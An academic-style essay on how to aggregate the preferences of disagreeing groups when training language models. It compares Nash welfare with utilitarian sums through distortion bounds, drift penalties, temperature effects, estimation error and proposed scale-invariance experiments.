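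| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing the better of two responses one point apart | Nash learning, worst case | Standard RLHF without a drift limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse, because choice rates reflect the strength of a preference only when choices are somewhat noisy. With fully deterministic choices, the worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even if the voting rule can randomise.

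The example behind the lower bound illustrates the utilitarian's complaint. With $\eta=5$, about 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses A, while the second chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, and the two effects cancel. Every pair of responses splits evenly, so no method can tell which response is A. Yet A's average utility is about 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for each of the others. With many responses, a method will almost certainly miss A and achieve only 1/2.53 of the highest possible average utility.

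A second comparison from each person might identify the enthusiasts, because their choices are correlated. However, Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. Both RLHF and Nash learning have this property, which most people would consider desirable.

When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the worst case for standard RLHF grows exponentially with $\eta$. An example adapted from the proof shows how. Suppose $\eta=10$ and there are three responses:

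| Response | Value to 99.98% of people | Value to the other 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

If C appears in comparisons about 30,000 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but the tiny minority makes B lose slightly less often, so B scores higher than A. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives C, and the limit on drift prevents the trained policy from giving it much more often. RLHF then chooses B over A, although A is worth 500 times as much on average. Nash learning compares A and B directly and chooses A, which wins 73% of the time.

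Real datasets are unlikely to be this lopsided, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. If the responses in each pair can also be correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\eta$. These are worst-case results, which limit what a method can guarantee but don't measure how it usually performs. Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by making a symmetry assumption for their sign estimator, which rules out populations like the one with 2.5% enthusiasts.

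The bounds rely on assumptions that provide a common unit, so they do not show that a developer can do without one. If everyone has the same temperature, a given choice rate corresponds to the same difference in utility for everyone. If the enthusiasts instead had ten times the temperature and ten times the utilities, they would make the same choices, but the loss from missing A would be a factor of 25 instead of 2.53. Without a limit on how much temperatures and utilities can vary, there would be no bound.

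The assumptions provide a zero as well. Moving the zero doesn't change how a sum ranks policies, but it does change the ratio between sums. If we add 1 to everybody's utility for every response, nobody's choices change, yet A is now only 1.5% better than the others. "At least 40% of the best possible welfare" therefore has no meaning until someone defines zero welfare, just as a Nash product has no meaning without a zero point.

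### Guarantees for each group

A policy can also do well on average across the population while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the same bound $D(\eta)$ for every group at once. Its method can give users different responses depending on their groups. The groups may overlap, each person makes only one comparison, and the data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. When a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the method's distortion for that group approaches 1 at any temperature.

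They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with simulated choices that followed the ratings exactly. Their bound gives no guarantee for such choices, but the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy from everybody's choices. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under ordinary Nash learning than under random serving.

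Each group's distortion compares its welfare only with the best it could have had, so multiplying all of one group's utilities by the same number leaves its distortion unchanged. The guarantee therefore doesn't require a common unit of utility across groups, but it does require a zero for each group and a common unit among the group's own members. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues got both by treating rescaled ratings as utilities, so an extra point from one coffee drinker counted as much as an extra point from another.

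## Whether the invariance survives in training

A utilitarian can accept the proof that Nash welfare is invariant to each group's unit and still doubt that the invariance matters in practice. The proof assumes exact values and a product with no other terms. Training also penalises drift from the reference policy, uses scores that contain errors, and includes prompts on which a group's consistency may vary, and any of these can make the unit matter again.

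### The drift penalty

Whether the penalty does any damage depends on where the developer subtracts it. One option is to subtract it from the sum of the logarithms of the gains:

$$\sum_g\log G_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Tripling Group 2's scores adds $\log 3$ to this objective for every policy and leaves the penalty alone, so the best policy stays the same. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the geometric mean instead, tripling one of two groups' scores gives

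$$\sqrt{3G_1G_2}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\sqrt3\Big(\sqrt{G_1G_2}-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt3}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The tripling therefore acts like dividing the penalty's weight by about 1.73.

A third option is to subtract the penalty from each group's gain before multiplying the gains. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) subtract it at this point, but they combine the resulting values in other ways. In a Nash product, the penalty's effect would then depend on the size of each group's scores, and drift would matter less for a group with larger scores.

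To compare the options, keep the zeros at S, but suppose the penalty uses a reference policy that gives Q 90% of the time and P 10%. (With a reference policy that always gives S, the penalty would be infinite for every other policy.) With $\beta=0.2$, the best share of P is:

| Objective | Original | Group 2's scores × 3 | Group 1's scores × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms, minus penalty | 38% | 38% | 38% |
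| Geometric mean, minus penalty | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| Product, with the penalty inside each gain | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| Average, minus penalty | 45% | 1% | 100% |

Under the geometric mean, tripling either group's scores weakens the penalty by the same amount and moves the policy closer to the two-thirds share it would choose with no penalty. Even tripling Group 2's scores makes the policy give Group 1's favourite more often. The effect shrinks as groups are added. With ten groups, tripling one group's scores is like dividing the penalty's weight by 1.12.

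A fixed limit on drift avoids the problem, because the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank policies within the limit in the same order. Gölz and colleagues prove for standard RLHF that a policy trained with a penalty is also the best of all policies that drift no further. The same reasoning applies to the geometric mean, since any policy with a higher mean and no more drift would also have scored higher under the penalty. A developer who adjusts $\beta$ until the policy has drifted by a chosen amount therefore restores the invariance. This does not help with the third option, where the penalty changes the trade-off between the groups.

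For the sum of logarithms, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_g\frac{r_g(x,y)}{G_g(\pi^*)}\Big).$$

Training divides each group's scores by that group's gain, so the unit cancels. Because the gains depend on the policy, training has to keep recomputing them. If gains are measured from the reference policy's value and training starts from that policy, every gain is zero at first and the formula is undefined. Adding a constant to the gains would fix this but make the result depend on the unit again. A developer could instead spend the first steps raising whichever gain is lowest, measured in standard deviations of that group's own scores, until all the gains are positive.

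*TriAlign* comes close to the first option, since it takes the logarithm of its product and limits drift with an implicit KL constraint. But it also estimates a baseline by averaging action values over all the agents, which assumes that those values share a common unit. Zhong and colleagues prove their main results without a penalty and say that including one would add a term to their error bound. Since they maximise a geometric mean, subtracting the penalty directly from it would give the second row of the table.

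### Temperature that varies by prompt

Nash welfare removes one unknown scale per group, not one per prompt. Suppose that half the prompts are medical questions and half are requests for recipes. Each prompt has two possible answers, and each group prefers a different one. A group gains nothing from the other group's favourite and the following amounts from its own:

| Prompts | Group 1 | Group 2 |
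|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 | 2 |
| Recipes | 2 | 1 |

If each group's temperature is constant across prompts, maximizing Nash welfare selects the responses Group 2 prefers on medical questions and those Group 1 prefers on recipes. Each group gains an average of 1 across prompts.

Now suppose that Group 2's members choose five times as randomly on medical questions, perhaps because the answers are hard to judge, but care about them as much as before. They pick their favourite answer 60% of the time instead of 88%, and that answer's fitted lead falls from 2 to 0.4. Maximizing Nash welfare now gives Group 1 its way on every medical question and on a quarter of the recipes. In terms of their true preferences, Group 1 gains 0.75 and Group 2 gains 0.375. Both do worse than before because the fitted scores no longer reflect that medical questions matter most to Group 2.

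The developer could apply Nash welfare to each prompt separately. A change of temperature on one prompt would then rescale the group's gains on that prompt only, and would not affect the result. In the example, each group gets its way half the time on every prompt and gains 0.75, whatever the temperatures are:

| Where the developer takes the product | Gains with constant temperatures | Gains when Group 2 is noisier on medical questions |
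|---|---|---|
| Over averages across prompts | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.75 and 0.375 |
| Within each prompt | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

Taking the product within each prompt rules out every trade between prompts, including beneficial ones. A possible compromise is to sort the prompts into topics on which a group's temperature is roughly constant, average within each topic, and multiply across both topics and groups. This still rules out trades between topics, and someone has to choose the topic boundaries.

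For tasks with many linked decisions, the two products also differ in how much computation they need. Fan and colleagues take the product separately for each run of an agent. They prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The product of averages does not have this problem when the environment is small and known.

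Some training methods rescale each prompt's rewards automatically. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a common training method) does not need rewards on different prompts to share a scale. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (the "group" in its name, not a group of annotators), subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the developer combines the annotator groups' scores first, this step cancels any factor that multiplies the whole combined reward, including the factor of 1.73, as long as the developer applies the penalty afterwards. It can't correct the ratio between two groups' units, because the scores are already mixed.

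Standardising each group's scores before combining them would remove the unknown scale for every group and prompt, but it assumes that every prompt matters equally to a group. In the example, all four favourites would then have the same lead, and Nash welfare would be the same for the trade that gives both groups 1 and the reverse trade, which gives both 0.5.

### Errors in small gains

Nash welfare responds to proportional changes, so an error of a given size matters more when the gain is smaller. Suppose one policy gives two groups gains of 2.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 1.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.60, so the first policy should rank higher. If the developer underestimates Group 1's gain from the first policy by 0.2, or 8%, the product falls to 0.66 and the first policy still ranks higher. If the developer instead underestimates Group 2's gain from it by 0.2, or 67%, the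 product falls to 0.24 and the second policy ranks higher.

Errors in estimating the gains also bias training towards groups that have gained little. A group's scores are weighted by one over its gain, so a gain of 0.3 should give a weight of 3.3. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the weight is 10 or 2, and the average is 6. For a gain of 2.4, an error of 0.2 in either direction raises the average weight by less than 1%.

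With limited data, temperature can also affect the result again through estimation error. Suppose a group prefers one response to another by one fitted point. With a hundred comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23, or 23% of the gap. If the group's temperature were three times as high, the gap would be a third of a point and the standard error about 0.20, or 61% of the gap. Nash welfare corrects for the smaller gap but not for the greater relative uncertainty. A developer would need more comparisons from the less consistent group to represent it equally well.

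*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on the welfare lost through errors in estimated scores. The paper uses a language model to propose reward functions for a system that decides which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a phone call, then selects a proposal by combining its scores on several goals. If every estimated score is between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true score, the selected proposal's welfare is at most a fraction $1-\alpha^2$ below the best, under any power mean. With $\alpha=0.9$, the loss is at most 19%. If a gain of 0.3 might be estimated as 0.1, then $\alpha$ is at most a third and the bound on the loss is no better than 89%.

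The sum has a second guarantee that Nash welfare lacks. If every group's estimated value is within 0.2 of the truth, the policy with the highest estimated average has a true average at most 0.4 below the best possible, however small the gains are.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study how much welfare an agent loses while it learns about its environment and serves several stakeholders. For Nash welfare, the loss grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders $n$, whereas for maximin it doesn't depend on $n$. But they define Nash welfare as the product of the stakeholders' values, without taking the $n$-th root. If each value can be as high as $H$, the product can reach $H^n$, so a large loss may still be a small share of the product. If we divide each of their upper bounds on the loss by the highest welfare that its rule allows, the bound for Nash welfare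 is only $n$ times the bound for maximin. The losses could still be proportionally large if the best achievable product is far below $H^n$, as it is when any stakeholder's gain is small.

Zhong and colleagues handle estimation error pessimistically. After the joint fit, their algorithm finds which other weights are plausible given each party's comparisons. For each policy, it takes each party's lowest value under any plausible weights and multiplies these values, then selects the policy with the highest product. In the example with gains of 2.4 and 0.3, subtracting a margin of 0.2 from every gain gives products of 0.22 and 0.26, so the algorithm would choose the second policy, whose smaller gain is a little further from zero.

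They prove that, with high probability, the welfare lost by the selected policy is below a bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound is larger if the comparisons provide little information about the kinds of responses that the best policy gives. It also grows with the number of features that drive the parties' preferences, but the comparisons needed to discover those features are spread over all the parties.

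The bound shrinks at the same rate for the sum, Nash welfare and maximin. This is consistent with the point about small gains because Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward, which stops any error from being large in proportion to the value. If the developer measured gains from the reference policy, those gains could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the proof would not apply.

### What the experiments tested

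Zhong and colleagues' simulation with 24 parties has three equally likely prompts and nine possible responses. The parties form three clusters, each with a favourite among the first three responses. The fourth response is a compromise, the next four are worth nothing to anyone, and everybody dislikes the ninth. Annotators compare each of the other eight responses only with the ninth. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times at each sample size and checked all 729 policies that give one fixed response per prompt.

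Fitting the parties jointly gave more accurate weights than fitting them independently. The average error was 0.40 against 0.62 with the least data, and 0.12 against 0.23 with the most. The policy selected for its Nash welfare also came closer to the best possible sum and the best possible minimum than a policy from pooled comparisons did. This is good evidence for keeping the parties' labels, but it does not test scale invariance. Every party chooses according to the same logistic curve and has a weight vector whose length is within 5% of 1, so all the parties have nearly the same unit.

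The paper gives enough detail to calculate how a change in one cluster's temperature would affect the best policy under Nash welfare. The simulation adds a constant of 8.5 to the scores. With the true scores, the best policy gives a different cluster's favourite for each of the three prompts. If the second cluster's temperature fell to a third of its value, its scores would triple, and the best policy would give that cluster's favourite for all three prompts. If each party's zero were instead set at its score for the ninth response, with no constant added, the best policy would give one favourite per cluster both before and after the change.

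In a 2023 experiment, Fan and colleagues rescaled a reward and trained again. Their agent moved around a small grid collecting gold, gems and swords, each of which counted as a separate user's reward. With equal rewards, an agent trained on a weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected roughly the same balanced mixture both times.

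This result directly demonstrates the invariance in a trained agent, but under favourable conditions. The researchers set the rewards themselves, so there were no annotators and no estimation error. Collecting nothing is also an obvious zero point. The agent stored its estimates in a table, which would be impossible for a language model.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), Williams trained small language models using 12 preference models. Each preference model was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices to judge a different principle, such as factuality or empathy. Williams compared seven ways of combining their scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. With GPT-2-medium as the trained model and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, all seven did much better than a single preference model, and the differences between them were indistinguishable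 from noise.

That result is little evidence about groups that disagree, because many of the principles favour the same responses, and rules for settling conflicts will perform alike when there are few conflicts. Williams also combined the scores for each response, not the average gains, and the formula for the geometric mean does not subtract a zero point. Even the weighted sum was partly protected from differences in unit, because Williams fitted its weights to a separate dataset of human preferences. If one preference model's scores had been three times as large, the fit would have given it a third of the weight.

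In Verma and colleagues' experiments, selecting by Nash welfare gave slightly worse results than selecting by the sum on every measure they considered relevant. But they had already divided each goal's improvement by its score under the default policy, because the scales varied so much. This gave the sum a common unit and removed Nash welfare's main advantage.

No published study appears to have rescaled one group's learned scores and then retrained a language model. More recent work does not do this either. *TriAlign* (2026) is designed to keep answers consistent across social groups, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining only to divide credit within a response.

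### How to test it

The basic test is easy to run for a developer who already has separate reward models for groups that disagree. They train a policy to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the groups' scores, then multiply one group's scores by three and train again with the same prompts and random seed. In theory, every update should be identical apart from rounding. If the policies differ by more than that, something in the software depends on the scale of the scores, such as an added constant or a fixed limit on extreme scores. A policy trained to maximise the sum of the scores themselves should change noticeably after the same rescaling, which would confirm that the groups disagree enough for the test to be informative.

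A harder test would change the annotators' temperature instead of the finished scores. It would need simulated annotators with known utilities, since nobody can set a real person's temperature. The developer would collect one set of comparisons at the original temperature and another with one group's temperature cut to a third, then fit new reward models and train new policies on each set. Repeating this with several seeds would show how much the policies vary by chance. If the policies from the two sets differed by more than that, regularisation, limited data or the network's generalisation would have distorted the relative sizes of the group's score gaps.

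Flipping some of the labels at random would not be a good substitute for a change of unit, because it shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a gap of one point shrinks to about 0.78 and a gap of three points to about 1.83. Even a perfect implementation of Nash welfare might then select a different policy.

The developer could then repeat the test with the temperature changed on only one topic. Theory predicts that Nash welfare over averages will fail in this case, and the experiment would measure how much the groups lose with realistic prompts. It should report each group's gains in the simulated annotators' true utilities, because a policy can score well on distorted rewards while leaving both groups worse off.
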